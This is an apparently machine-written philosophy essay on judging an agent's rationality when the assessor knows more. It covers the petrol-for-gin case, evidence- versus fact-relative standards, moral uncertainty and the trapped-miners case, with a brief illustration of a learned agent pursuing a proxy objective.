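# Judging an Agent's Rationality When the Judge Knows More

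## What does it mean to act on uncertain reasons?

To act on uncertain reasons is to do something because of a consideration that may turn out not to support doing it. People often act this way because they have to choose before they know all the facts. When such a choice goes wrong, philosophers ask whether the person was irrational or only unlucky, and they often start from a case in Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the liquid in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. Williams asks whether the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it.

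Williams thinks it would be very odd to tell the man that he has a reason to drink what is in the bottle; the natural thing to say is that he only thinks he has one. Yet if he drinks, his wish for gin and his false belief about the bottle explain his action in the same way they would if the bottle did hold gin. One could therefore stipulate that the man does have a reason. Williams declines, because talk of a person's reasons would then concern only the explanation of his behaviour and not his rationality. He concludes that the man has no reason to drink, but that if he drinks he is still, "relative to his false belief, acting rationally". It follows that people can both believe they have reasons they lack and be unaware of reasons they have. The man is wrong in thinking he has a reason to drink, and he doesn't know that he has a reason to put the bottle down.

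The word "reason" has three senses here. A *normative reason* is a consideration that in fact counts in favour of an action. The fact that the bottle holds petrol is a normative reason to leave it alone. An *explanatory reason* is a fact that helps explain why the agent acted, in this case the fact that the drinker believed the petrol was gin. An *apparent reason* is a consideration that seems to the agent, given the information he has, to count in favour of the action. The drinker's apparent reason is that the bottle holds gin.

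Explanatory and apparent reasons are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes them using the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. The fact that he believes this explains the killing. But when Othello deliberates, he thinks about her infidelity, which never happened, and not about his own beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether to call her supposed infidelity a reason at all. Some hold that reasons are facts, so Othello only treated something as a reason; others hold that he acted for a reason, which was a false proposition. The label makes little difference to how one should judge him. But it does matter that appearances can differ from the facts in either direction, since, as Sylvan (2015) writes in *What Apparent Reasons Appear to Be*, "not all objective facts are apparent, and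 not all apparent facts are real".

### Three standards

Williams does not say how the man came to believe that the stuff was gin, but this matters a good deal. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, fill in the story in two ways. In Cleverly Disguised Petrol, the liquid looks and smells like gin and tonic, and a barman has just handed it over in response to an order for one. In Obviously Petrol, the liquid looks and smells like petrol and is standing in a mechanic's garage, but the man still believes it is gin and tonic. The two versions differ only in the man's evidence, since in both the liquid is petrol and he believes it is gin and tonic.

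There are accordingly at least three bodies of information by which one can judge what he does. The *fact-relative* standard uses all the facts, including those that nobody present knows. The *evidence-relative* standard uses the evidence that the agent had. The *belief-relative* standard uses what the agent believed, however he came to believe it. The verdicts of Fogal and Worsnip are these:

| Standard | Disguised petrol, in the bar | Obvious petrol, in the garage |
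|---|---|---|
| Fact-relative | Refrain | Refrain |
| Evidence-relative | Drink | Refrain |
| Belief-relative | Drink | Drink |

In Williams's case, the facts favour not drinking, while the man's beliefs favour drinking. We can't tell what his evidence favours without knowing what he could see and smell.

Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, distinguished similar senses of "wrong", and his definitions also provide a procedure for judging acts. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not knowing everything that matters*, an act is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense supposing that the agent's beliefs about the facts were true. The evidence-relative sense replaces those beliefs with the ones that the available evidence gives decisive reason to hold. The man in the bar had such evidence that his glass held gin and tonic. If it did, drinking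 from it would be sensible, so drinking is sensible relative to his evidence. In the garage, the same procedure starts from a different belief and gives the opposite verdict.

Fogal and Worsnip describe the evidence-relative notion as intermediate between the fact-relative and belief-relative notions. It is intermediate in how much it depends on the agent's point of view, but its verdicts need not fall between those of the other two. Suppose a prankster doctors real gin to look and smell like petrol and leaves it in the garage. A man who drinks it, convinced against all appearances that it is gin, does well by the facts and by his own beliefs but badly by his evidence. So neither a good outcome nor a bad one proves how well someone responded to the evidence.

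The evidence-relative standard needs some account of what a person's evidence is. Fogal and Worsnip do not offer a full one, but they insist that a person's evidence cannot consist of everything the person believes, because an unfounded prejudice would then be evidence for whatever further conclusions followed from it. The terminology can also mislead. Many authors speak of "objective" and "subjective" reasons, but some use "subjective" for evidence-relative reasons and others for belief-relative ones. A few epistemologists use "objective" for the evidence-relative kind.

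### What "rational" can mean

Calling the drinker irrational could mean that his attitudes do not fit together, which philosophers call a failure of *structural rationality*, or incoherence. It could also mean that he has responded badly to his reasons, a failure of *substantive rationality*.

Fogal and Worsnip illustrate the difference between having coherent beliefs and following the evidence with a man called Tom, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. Tom is already irrational, since his evidence is against his being Superman. If he also believes that he cannot fly, because he has tried several times and failed, he seems irrational in a further respect. His evidence supports this new belief, so the further fault must lie in its conflict with his other beliefs. Tom's brother Tim shares the Superman beliefs but thinks he can fly. Tim's beliefs are more coherent than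 Tom's, but less well supported by the evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) points out that an assessor can judge whether an agent is coherent without knowing anything about her situation or what information she had. Suppose someone intends to go to medical school, believes that she must sit the entrance exam to get there, and does not intend to sit it. She is incoherent whatever her prospects are. Whether it is sensible for her to aim at medical school depends on what she could know about the costs, her chances and whether she would like being a doctor. To find incoherence, the assessor needs to know only what the agent believed and intended, so there is no need to appeal to facts she lacked. A criticism based on evidence-relative reasons can also avoid appealing to such facts, but the assessor then has to find out what the evidence was.

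John Broome thinks that "rational" just means coherent. In his example, Lois doesn't know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason for her not to eat the fish, but she is not irrational if she eats it. Broome infers that rationality cannot consist in responding to reasons. Fogal and Worsnip reply that the example shows only that rationality doesn't consist in responding to fact-relative reasons. They add that the man who drinks in the garage may be perfectly coherent: he wants gin and tonic, believes that he has some, and drinks it. On Broome's view he is no more irrational than the man in the bar, which is hard to accept. They also point out that Broome himself describes a false belief as free of irrationality because good, though misleading, evidence supports it, which uses the word in the sense he rejects. On the evidence-relative reading of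 substantive rationality, the man in the bar may rationally drink and the man in the garage may not, which seems right.

It seems better to distinguish incoherence from failure to respond to evidence, because an assessor will need different information to support each complaint. Ralph Wedgwood treats every failure to respond to evidence as incoherence in a broad sense. On roughly this view, one could say that the man in the garage is incoherent because his belief clashes with what he sees and smells. But some failures involve no clash that the agent could notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a baseball fan who believes that the Orioles will win today because she overrates the strength of her evidence. She is mistaken about what her evidence supports, but her attitudes don't contradict one another.

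A person can do what the facts favour and still seem irrational. Safaei (2024), in *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons*, describes Bernard, who is in a bar and has rationally concluded that he has decisive reason to drink from a glass that, unknown to him, holds petrol. Suppose that Bernard leaves the glass alone. He has done the best thing by the facts, but he has also acted against his own reasonable judgement without being able to justify it, and that looks irrational. Defenders of the link between rationality and reasons reply that Bernard's restraint matches his reasons but does not respond to them, because he has no idea that the glass holds petrol. Lord (2013), in *The Importance of Being Rational*, builds this distinction into his definition, on which an action is rational if the agent possesses strong enough reasons for it and performs it for those reasons. Possessing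 a reason requires some epistemic access to the relevant fact. Lord's example concerns belief. Suppose I saw you yawn, which is good evidence that you slept badly. If I believe that you slept badly only because it is Tuesday and I have a groundless theory about your Monday nights, my belief is not rational, even though I had a good reason for it available. Two people can thus do the same thing with the same evidence and deserve different verdicts, so an assessor has to know why the agent acted as well as what evidence the agent had.

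González de Prado Salas (2018) notes in *Rationality, Appearances, and Apparent Facts* that calling someone irrational normally means criticising how they responded. Many philosophers take openness to criticism as a sign that someone has gone against decisive reasons. Bernard's restraint would be a counterexample, since he is open to criticism for it even though the facts supported it. González de Prado Salas therefore gives up this connection and holds that a person can deserve criticism for ignoring reasons that were merely apparent.

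Parfit (2001) distinguished what we have most reason to do from what it is most rational for us to do. He tied rationality to the agent's beliefs, whereas Fogal and Worsnip tie it to the evidence. On either view, the two are the same for someone who knows the relevant facts and responds to them properly. They can differ when the agent is ignorant or mistaken, and usually only a better-informed judge can see that they do.

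### Agent and assessor

The *agent* is whoever acts, whether a person, an institution or a machine. Fabienne Peter, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, treats agent and assessor as two standpoints that may be occupied by different people, or by one person at different times. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2017), Peter also allows the assessor to be an institution, such as a court. The man in the bar becomes his own assessor when he tastes what is in the glass. In one of Peter's examples, a woman sees that a difficult decision is starting to divide her colleagues, judges it best to keep out of the way until things calm down, and watches the divisions deepen. Early intervention would have ended the conflict, as she may well see a month later. Peter calls this a bad action, meaning that the agent acted for what she took to be a good reason, but a less uncertain assessor recognises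 that it was not one.

The colleague's position also differs from the drinker's. Someone who wonders whether her watch is right, and so whether she will catch her train, is uncertain about a matter of fact, which Peter classes as primarily theoretical uncertainty. *Practical uncertainty* is uncertainty about how to act, and it can include uncertainty about how to weigh an action's consequences. An agent can also be badly placed without feeling any doubt, like the man in the bar, who is quite sure of himself.

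Peter distinguishes the two standpoints by how much uncertainty each faces, and she concentrates on cases in which the agent faces more. The agent can also know more than the judge, or each can know things the other doesn't. A court that hears a case against a surgeon knows how the operation ended, but may know far less than the surgeon did about what was visible in the operating theatre at the time. A court in that position is well placed to apply the fact-relative standard but not the evidence-relative one. Objectivists and perspectivists disagree about whether its extra knowledge should also settle what the surgeon ought to have done. Objectivists say that all the facts count, while perspectivists count only those within the agent's perspective.

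A *learned agent* is a computer program whose behaviour nobody wrote out rule by rule. The program tries things, its designers score the results, and an automatic process adjusts its internal settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The *intended objective* is what the designers want the program to pursue, and a *proxy objective* is a different objective that coincided with it during training. Suppose the designers train a program to find its way out of mazes, and every exit in the training mazes happens to have a green door. Heading for green doors then earns the same score as heading for exits. In a maze with a grey exit and a green cupboard, the program may go straight to the cupboard. An *overseer* is an assessor who uses verdicts on the agent's behaviour to train it, correct it or stop it. The overseer of the maze program knows where the exit is, but cannot tell from this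 one run whether the program mistook the cupboard for the exit, much as the man mistook petrol for gin, or had never learned to look for exits at all.

The first question is whether an action can be rational when the reason behind it was bad. If it can, the assessor still sees a gap between what the agent did and what would have been best, and needs a way to model and measure that gap. Another question is how to judge a learned agent, whose goal is as open to doubt as its beliefs about the facts.

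## Can an action be rational if the reason behind it was a bad one?

The man who drinks petrol because a barman has served it to him as gin and tonic acts for a bad reason but still seems rational. His case is unusual, but Peter thinks that people act for bad reasons all the time without being tricked. In one of her examples, a man feels slighted, judges that he ought to assert himself, and starts talking about his achievements. His friends find him too dominant and ignore him. Peter's explanation of such cases implies that an action can be rational even when the reason for it was bad, and that uncertainty makes this common.

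### Why bad actions are puzzling

Peter begins with the *Guise of the Good*, the thesis that when people act intentionally, they act for what they believe or take to be good reasons, by which she means normative reasons. The thesis allows for error, since someone can mistake a bad reason for a good one. Peter wouldn't find occasional mistakes surprising, but she is puzzled that they seem to happen so often, given that everyone is trying to act for good reasons. She takes it to be obvious that bad actions are everywhere and does not try to count them.

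The thesis would be empty if anything that could move a person counted as a good reason. If every desire did, nobody who acted on a desire could act for a bad reason, and there would be no difference between what people desire and what is worth desiring. So anyone who defends the thesis needs to explain which considerations an agent could take to be good reasons.

Kieran Setiya denies the thesis. As Peter reports his view, an action is intentional if some reason explains it, even if the agent doesn't think the reason is good. Setiya doesn't argue for this by pointing to bad actions, but if he is right, the puzzle disappears, because people who can act without regarding their reasons as good will often act for bad ones. Peter replies with an argument from Joseph Raz. An agent could usually act on any of several considerations, but he acts on a particular one. The man who felt slighted could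 have asked his friends what was wrong, or gone home. To explain why he asserted himself instead, we have to mention which reasons he thought were good.

This reply does not seem decisive. People also choose between their motives out of habit or on a whim, and someone who lights a cigarette while thinking she has no good reason to do so appears to light it intentionally. Peter would call her action defective and not fully intentional, but Setiya need not accept that. Whoever is right, the question about rationality still arises for anyone who acts for what he takes to be a good reason, whether or not everyone who acts does so.

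### Two ways of arriving at a reason

Those who accept the Guise of the Good disagree about what good reasons are. Realists hold that facts give us reasons whatever we want or believe, and that someone deciding what to do is trying to recognise those reasons. Constitutivists hold that a consideration becomes a reason when someone reasoning well endorses it. Christine Korsgaard, a leading constitutivist, holds that reasoning well means following two principles from Kant. The Categorical Imperative is, roughly, to act only on principles that one could will everyone to act on, and the Hypothetical Imperative is to take the means to one's ends.

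Peter thinks that realists and constitutivists have each noticed something that practical reasoning does. Its *orientation function* is to respond to what isn't up to us. It isn't up to me that I cannot fly, and according to realists it also isn't up to me that I usually have no reason to harm others. Its *settling function* is to decide what to treat as a reason, which is up to us because we can step back from a motive and ask whether to endorse it. Peter rejects the constitutivists' larger claim that all reasons come from reasoning, because even careful reasoning could reach any conclusion if there were no normative facts to constrain it. She proposes instead that people rely on their beliefs about reasons where they can, and decide what to treat as a reason when those beliefs don't determine an answer.

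Uncertainty can limit, to different degrees, how well an agent's beliefs about her reasons guide her. *Normative outcome uncertainty* is uncertainty about what an action would bring about and how this would affect the agent's reasons. A donor may not know whether a charity can keep its commitments. She still has her beliefs about why giving is good, but she must also judge how much the risk weakens her reason to give to this charity, and whether she now has better reason to give to another. *Normative circumstance uncertainty* is uncertainty about whether one has described the situation correctly. You may think the important fact is that your friend needs help, when it is actually that you feel a need to control him. Estimating probabilities doesn't help here until you have thought of both descriptions, and the correct one may never have occurred to you. This is also a problem for formal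 models of choice.

Peter illustrates this second kind of uncertainty with a story from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. A mother, M, feels hostile to her daughter-in-law, D, whom she finds good-hearted but unpolished, pert, sometimes rude and always juvenile. She thinks her son has married beneath him. But M tells herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as spontaneous rather than undignified, and delightfully youthful rather than tiresome. Murdoch lets us suppose that D is by now absent or dead, to make clear that only M's view of her has changed.

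Murdoch describes M discovering the truth about D. Peter is more interested in the moment before the discovery, when M has begun to doubt her first description of D but has no other to replace it. If D is vulgar, M may have good reason to help her improve. If D is joyful, M would do better to share her joy. M's beliefs about reasons can guide her only once she has a description of D, so they can't guide her yet.

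M cannot simply wait, however. Someone who doubts that he has hands because of a sceptical argument can suspend belief, at least in the seminar room, but M has to treat her daughter-in-law, D, in some way. According to Peter, she should therefore ask what she could endorse as a good reason given that she doesn't know what D is like. She might decide to give D the benefit of the doubt, or to look for shared interests. Her reason for being tolerant would then be that she may be misjudging D, and she can have this reason before she knows whether she is.

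Peter's other illustration comes from Raz. Miners are voting on whether to accept redundancy pay from managers who want to close their colliery. One miner is voting to stay. Asked whether he hopes to keep the pit open, he replies, "No hope. Just principles." Some philosophers think he is a counterexample to the Guise of the Good, since he doesn't expect his vote to achieve anything. On Peter's reading, the miner does take himself to have a good reason. He can't rely on the belief that his vote will save the pit, so he settles on a principle such as solidarity or integrity, consistent with what he has endorsed in related circumstances.

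M is the better example because she really is unsure what to do. The miner says he has no hope, which suggests he is fairly sure the pit will close. He may also believe that solidarity is a good reason to vote against closure whatever happens, in which case he has never had to go beyond his beliefs about reasons.

### Bad actions, mistakes and defective actions

Peter explains why people who try to act for good reasons so often fail to. Under severe uncertainty, an agent must settle on something, and a consideration she may properly endorse can conflict with the reasons the facts provide. An assessor with more evidence then sees the conflict. Peter distinguishes a bad action of this kind from a *mistake*, in which the agent breaks a norm of reasoning, and from a *defective action*, in which she does not act for what she takes to be a good reason.

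If the woman who keeps out of her colleagues' dispute thought the matter over carefully, and it seemed best on her evidence to let tempers cool, she acted badly in Peter's sense but made no mistake. If two colleagues had written to ask her to step in, and she misread their messages as requests to stay away, her reasoning contained a mistake. If she knew she had no good reason to hold back, but held back anyway because she broke off her deliberation too soon, her action was defective. The dispute gets worse in all three versions, so an assessor who knows only that it got worse cannot tell which version is true.

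To find an action bad, the assessor has to be better placed to judge the agent's reason, and knowing the outcome only sometimes helps with that. If the pit closes despite the miner's vote, this does not show that solidarity was a bad reason, because keeping the pit open was not why he voted. But the woman kept out of the dispute to let it die down, so the fact that it grew does count against her reason.

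Korsgaard denies that a bad action can be faultless as an action. As Peter reports her view, principles of practical reason are what make someone a rational agent, and bad actions are "bad as actions" because they fall short of those principles. This view fits a person who acts against her own judgement much better than it fits the careful version of the woman at work. If the woman's reasoning met every principle, then on Korsgaard's view the consideration she endorsed was a genuine reason, and the assessor has nothing to correct. If the assessor does have something to correct, Korsgaard must find a flaw in the woman's reasoning, and there may have been none.

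Peter's own view is not entirely clear here. She grants that settling can sometimes pick out a genuine normative reason, of a different kind from the reasons that facts provide, and she writes that what counts as a good reason may differ between the two standpoints. This could mean that the woman's reason was good from her standpoint and bad from the assessor's. It would be simpler to say that her reason was never good but she was entitled to think it was. That is enough to make her action both rational and bad, without making the goodness of a reason depend on the standpoint.

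Another problem is that the people in Peter's opening examples don't seem to be settling anything. The man who feels slighted judges that he should assert himself, and the woman judges that she should withdraw. Neither appears to have suspended belief. They seem more like the man in the bar, who confidently believes something false. If so, much bad action comes from false beliefs that people were justified in holding, and settling explains only the cases in which the agent felt uncertain.

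### What would stop a rationalization?

Settling on a reason that one can endorse may sound too easy, since people who have already decided what they want to do are good at finding respectable reasons for it. Peter largely leaves open which norms govern settling, but she suggests that they include requirements of consistency and are less demanding than Korsgaard's. She adds that whatever norm governs belief also constrains settling, but she doesn't say what that norm is.

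Peter imagines M ending her deliberation with "what the hell, trying to help her become a better person can't be wrong". Peter counts this as settling because M takes the consideration to be good enough in the circumstances, even though she ends up where she began. But Peter also holds that an action is defective if the agent breaks off deliberation too soon. M's response looks very much like breaking off too soon, and Peter offers no test for distinguishing that from settling.

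Still, her remarks exclude some rationalizations. If M's evidence is that D would hate to be improved, M cannot endorse improving her on the ground that she would be grateful. Requiring consistency excludes more, if the requirement covers what the agent does on other occasions. The miner's appeal to solidarity is credible if he has made sacrifices to support his workmates before, and less credible if he has accepted every previous offer that suited him. Likewise, if M enjoys bluntness in her own friends, she cannot consistently treat it as a fault that D needs to cure.

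Other rationalizers deceive themselves. The woman at work may have been afraid to take a stand without realizing it, and may have told herself that the dispute would blow over. Peter says such people's responses are not transparent to them and so not fully intentional. A self-deceived rationalizer therefore does not perform a bad action in Peter's sense. This classification seems right, but it is hard to apply because the assessor must find out what really moved the agent, and the agent cannot report it.

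None of these constraints would stop a well-informed, consistent and sincere person who endorses a terrible principle. Whether this person's action could be rational depends on whether false beliefs about what matters are like false beliefs about the facts. The case for rational error is strongest for beliefs about the facts, so we begin with those.

### False beliefs about the facts

Peter leaves open which norm governs belief, and whether the man in the bar made a mistake depends on the answer. If people should believe what their evidence supports, he complied with the norm. If they should believe only what they know, he broke it, because his belief was false and nobody can know something false. His drinking would then be a mistake in Peter's sense. Timothy Williamson defends a view of this stricter kind. Comesaña, in *A Plea for Falsehoods*, defends the more lenient one with an example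 about action.

You want to meet a friend whom you cannot contact. He has told you he will go to the cinema if it rains and to the park if it doesn't, and the forecast gives a 90 per cent chance of rain. Meeting him is worth 9 to you in either place, being alone in the park is worth 8, and being alone at the cinema is worth 1. If you take him at his word, there are only two possibilities, and you can weight each choice's results by their probabilities to find its expected value.

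| | Rain, friend at the cinema (0.9) | No rain, friend in the park (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the park | 8 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Go to the cinema | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |

So you go to the cinema. Comesaña considers two ways this could turn out badly. In the first, it stays dry and your friend is in the park. You knew this might happen, and everyone agrees that you were rational to take the chance. In the second, it rains, but your friend goes to the park anyway. Here you relied on a false belief. You believed what he told you, so you gave no weight to the possibility that it would rain and he would be in the park. Comesaña thinks you were rational in this case too.

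He uses this judgement as a premise. He argues that if you act rationally on the basis of a belief, it must be rational for you to hold it. Since people can act rationally on the basis of false beliefs, he concludes that false beliefs can be rational. He expects most people to accept the premise about action before they do any philosophy, but he also defends it against the view that you should take for granted only what you know.

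On that rival view, what you ought to do depends on whether your friend keeps his word. If he does, you know his plan and should go to the cinema. If he doesn't, you never knew his plan, and should have relied only on how likely his telling you made it. Suppose his telling you made it 90 per cent likely that he would do as he said. The park then has an expected value of 8.18 and the cinema only 7.56, so you should have gone to the park. But you would have had the same information in either case. Comesaña objects that what it was rational for you to do cannot depend on a difference you could not rationally have believed was there. He also imagines asking someone who follows the rival view why he is heading for the park. The man agrees that it will probably rain, that his friend is very honest and that nothing suggests the friend is lying, but he cannot say why he doesn't take his friend's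 word.

Williamson replies that people with such false beliefs have an excuse, because they believe what a rational person in their position would believe, but that this doesn't make their beliefs rational. Comesaña answers that the excuse may soften the verdict on the person who trusted his friend, but the rival view also implies that it would have been rational to distrust the friend. Calling trust excusable doesn't make that more plausible.

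Comesaña's general point seems right, but his example depends on how much you can trust your friend's word. With these values, the cinema is the better choice only if the chance that your friend is in the park is less than one in nine. Given the forecast, you would have to be at least 98.6 per cent confident that he will do as he said. Comesaña himself says that the park is the rational choice if you infer the plan from your friend's testimony and the testimony makes it only 90 per cent likely. Your trip to the cinema is therefore rational only if you were entitled to treat his word as settled. An assessor has to ask what the agent could take for granted before she asks how well the agent weighed the rest.

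This defence does not extend to the man who drinks obvious petrol in the garage. If you believe your friend is at the cinema only because a Ouija board spelled it out, Parfit would still call it rational to go there. Comesaña would not, because he thinks rational action requires rational belief. He accepts that nothing you do based on your belief about your friend will be fully rational. This does not trouble him, because you caused the problem and can solve it by forming your beliefs on better grounds.

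### False beliefs about what matters

A person can have all the relevant facts and still be wrong about which of them matter. In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Elizabeth Harman (2015) argues that this kind of error does not excuse wrongdoing. She is writing about blame and about what a person *subjectively* should do, meaning what he should do given his state of mind. In one of her cases, Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to believe is the cure, but it is poison. In another, Max, who works for a Mafia family, is sincerely convinced that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people when the family's finances are at stake. Both do something terrible while believing they are doing what they should. Harman thinks that Anne is blameless and that Max is as clear a case of a blameworthy person as one could find.

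Harman uses Max to argue against what she calls *uncertaintism*, the view that what people subjectively should do depends on how likely they think various moral claims are to be true. On this view, someone who is certain that he is morally required to kill does what he subjectively should when he kills. But we do not blame people for doing what they subjectively should. Uncertaintism therefore implies that Max is blameless. Since he isn't, Harman concludes that uncertaintism is false.

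Harman argues that we can explain why Anne is blameless without supposing that moral ignorance excuses anyone. The argument is a reply to those who might defend Max by saying that his ignorance is no different from Anne's. Anne does not know that she is poisoning her husband, so she is unaware of the feature that makes her action wrong. Max, however, knows that he is killing innocent people. To excuse him as well, we would need the stronger principle that people are to blame only if they know about the feature and also realise that it makes their action wrong. Anne's case does not support that principle. On Harman's view, we blame people for failing to care about the things that in fact matter, such as the lives of innocent people.

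The same difference appears when people are merely unsure. Barbara, a police officer, has promised to practise her shooting, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a cleaner is moving about behind the targets. She clearly should not shoot. Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to some conservative speeches, he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. If the wrong would be grave enough, uncertaintists seem committed to saying that Bob should break his promise. Harman thinks that Bob should teach Sue, and that she could reasonably resent him if he refused.

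Some philosophers would blame Max for how he formed his beliefs, arguing that he can't have thought hard enough about morality. But Harman points out that ethics is difficult. A man could think about it as much as most people do, listen to the arguments against him, and decide that his critics have fallen for a weak morality. She also thinks that blaming Max only for thinking badly understates his guilt, since he kills people he knows are innocent.

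Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies that people who are unsure about morality need guidance, and that Harman's view provides none. If I do not know which moral theory is true, I cannot follow the advice to do what the true one requires. I can only make my *best try* at acting as I have reason to act, which means taking account of how likely the various theories are. Harman presumably does something like this when a moral question puzzles her. M does it too when she gives D the benefit of the doubt, so Sepielli's argument supports Peter's claim that there are better and worse ways of settling on a reason when one's beliefs do not decide the question.

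Sepielli responds to Bob's case by distinguishing a person's confidence in a moral claim from the probability that the claim is true. Bob is 10 per cent confident in the conservative view of women, but Sepielli puts its probability at about zero. Sepielli holds that Bob's subjective obligations depend on the probability, so on this version of uncertaintism Bob should teach his daughter to drive. Sepielli also suggests that only some moral errors excuse. A person who accepts a complicated theory with a well-hidden inconsistency shows a lack of cleverness, whereas Bob's error reflects a flaw in his character.

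This answer is hard to reconcile with the argument from guidance. Sepielli says that when he calls the probability zero, he is expressing his own confidence, and Bob would express his by saying that there is a 10 per cent chance. Yet Sepielli also writes that an action cannot be someone's best try unless that person is sure that it is, and Bob is not sure that he should teach Sue. If Bob's best try depends on how things look to him, it may be to refuse her, and Harman's objection applies again. If it depends on the probabilities as Sepielli sees them, the verdict on Bob is right, but it is made from an assessor's standpoint and in a form that Bob could not use.

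Sepielli's other proposal avoids this problem by giving up the search for a single verdict. Harman describes a woman, Mary, who trusts a bad method of reasoning and sees that it leads to a conclusion. Harman says Mary should not believe the conclusion, because trusting the method doesn't make it good. For Sepielli, believing it is not *first-order rational*, because her evidence doesn't support it, but it is *second-order rational*, because it follows by a method she accepts. He thinks the two cannot be added up into an overall score. For actions, first-order rightness depends on the probable facts together with the true moral theory, and second-order rightness depends on the probabilities of the different moral theories.

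A person who is unsure about morality might also be unsure how to act under that uncertainty, and then unsure how to deal with this further uncertainty. If this went on forever, there would be no best try. Sepielli answers that the recommendations may converge even if the doubts never end. He is unsure whether to follow the most probable theory or to give extra weight to theories on which more is at stake, but he thinks the second policy is much more likely to be right. Every method he considers for choosing between the two policies leads to the action that the second one favours. This need not always happen, but it shows that a person can sometimes settle on an action without first settling every question about how to decide.

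Brian Weatherson raises a different objection, about motives. Suppose Martha thinks eating meat is probably permissible but might be seriously wrong, so she turns down a steak. Weatherson argues that she cannot be doing it for the cow, whose interests she does not value. She must want to avoid wrongdoing as such, whatever it turns out to be, and he thinks this is the wrong thing to care about. Sepielli responds in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* that Martha may well be moved by the cow's interests. She thinks they might matter and can care about them to a corresponding degree, just as someone who thinks a shop might be open can have a reason to drive there. This seems a good reply. It also means that an agent who settles on a reason under uncertainty may care about the thing whose importance she doubts, and need not be looking for a way to justify herself.

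A single formal model can include both kinds of uncertainty, and Dietrich and Jabarian, in *Decision under normative uncertainty*, hold that a comprehensive decision theory must address both. Harman could accept that such a model would show how Bob should act if he were guided by his moral doubts, but she thinks he shouldn't be guided by them.

Even if Harman is right about blame, Max may still be rational in the sense that his beliefs and intentions fit together, since a coherent killer can be blamed. But he responds badly to his reasons, because he knows that his victims are innocent and gives this too little weight. Anne is coherent and does not respond badly to her reasons. M is harder to place, since her doubts about her daughter-in-law, D, are partly about the facts and partly about what matters. M could be wrong about whether D means to be rude, which is a question of fact, through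 no fault of her own. Whether it is bad to be brusque and unceremonious is a question of value, and M could be wrong about that even if she knew everything about how D behaves. If M was cold to D because she misread D's intentions on good evidence, her action may have been bad yet rational in the way that Anne's was. M cannot be defended this way if she knew that D meant well but thought unpolished people worth less.

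## Whose information decides what the agent ought to have done?

Anne gave her dying husband what she had every reason to believe was the cure, but it was poison. She acted rationally, which leaves open whether she did what she ought to have done. Those who say she ought to have withheld it judge her by facts she didn't have, while those who say she did what she ought to have done judge her by her evidence. Much of the recent debate between these two positions concerns stranger cases, in which the agent knows that she is not doing what is best given the facts.

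### The trapped miners

The best-known version of the case is in *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010), which takes it from Parfit, who credits Donald Regan. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and as far as the rescuers can tell, the two are equally likely. Floodwater is rising, and there are only enough sandbags to block one shaft. If the rescuers block the miners' shaft, all the water goes into the empty one. If they block the empty shaft, all the water goes to the miners. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway, and the lowest miner dies.

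| Action | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | All ten live | All ten die |
| Block shaft B | All ten die | All ten live |
| Block neither shaft | One dies | One dies |

Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft, and they think people with very different moral views would agree. Losing one life for certain is better than taking an even chance of losing ten. Yet the rescuers know that the best choice on the facts is to block whichever shaft the miners are in, which would save everyone, but they can't tell which shaft that is.

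Frank Jackson gave a medical case with the same structure in 1991. A doctor has three drugs for a patient with a skin complaint. The first would relieve the complaint but not cure it. One of the remaining two would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor cannot find out which is which. She should prescribe the first drug, even though she is certain one of the others would be better.

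Anne thought she was doing the best thing by the facts, so one can describe her as trying to do what the facts required and failing. The doctor is not trying to do that. If she were, she would have to choose between the cure and the killer, with an even chance of killing her patient. It is therefore not enough to tell people to aim at whatever is best by the facts and to forgive them when they miss.

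### Advice and guidance

*Objectivism* is the view that an agent ought to do whatever is best given all the facts, known and unknown. *Perspectivism* is the view that she ought to do whatever is best given the facts within her perspective. On one version, these are the facts she knows when she acts. Objectivists conclude that the rescuers ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in, while perspectivists conclude that they ought to block neither.

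The best argument for objectivism comes from the way people give advice. Suppose a rescuer says, "I ought to leave both shafts open", and an adviser who knows where the miners are replies, "No, you ought to block shaft A." If "ought" concerned only the rescuer's information, his reply would be false, and he could easily see that, since she has correctly worked out what her information supports. But his reply seems true, and it seems to contradict what she said rather than change the subject. Judith Thomson remarked that when people ask for her moral advice, she does not only study what they believe. She takes it to be her job "to find out what is the case". The rescuer would presumably want her adviser to do the same.

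Perspectivists can reply that the adviser changes the rescuer's information by speaking. Once he has told her to block shaft A, she has evidence that the miners are there, so she ought to block it given her own information. Benjamin Kiesewetter, a leading perspectivist, has defended the view against the argument from disagreement. A natural way to defend it is to let what people ought to do depend on the information they will have when they must act. Kolodny and MacFarlane, who are not objectivists themselves, think this kind of reply fails. If the two speakers are talking about the rescuer's information at different times, their claims are compatible, and the adviser has no reason to begin with "No". The reply also requires the rescuer to believe him. If she has good reason to think he is malicious or badly informed, she does not learn where the miners are, and perspectivists must say that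 his advice is false. Finally, the adviser would also believe that she ought to block shaft A, and his belief alone does not change her information.

The point about distrust does not seem very damaging. If a rescuer has good reason to think a man is lying, she would be reckless to stake ten lives on his word, and a perspectivist can say that she ought not to. The point about belief is harder to answer. An onlooker who silently thinks that she ought to block shaft A does not seem to be mistaken, even though he gives her no information.

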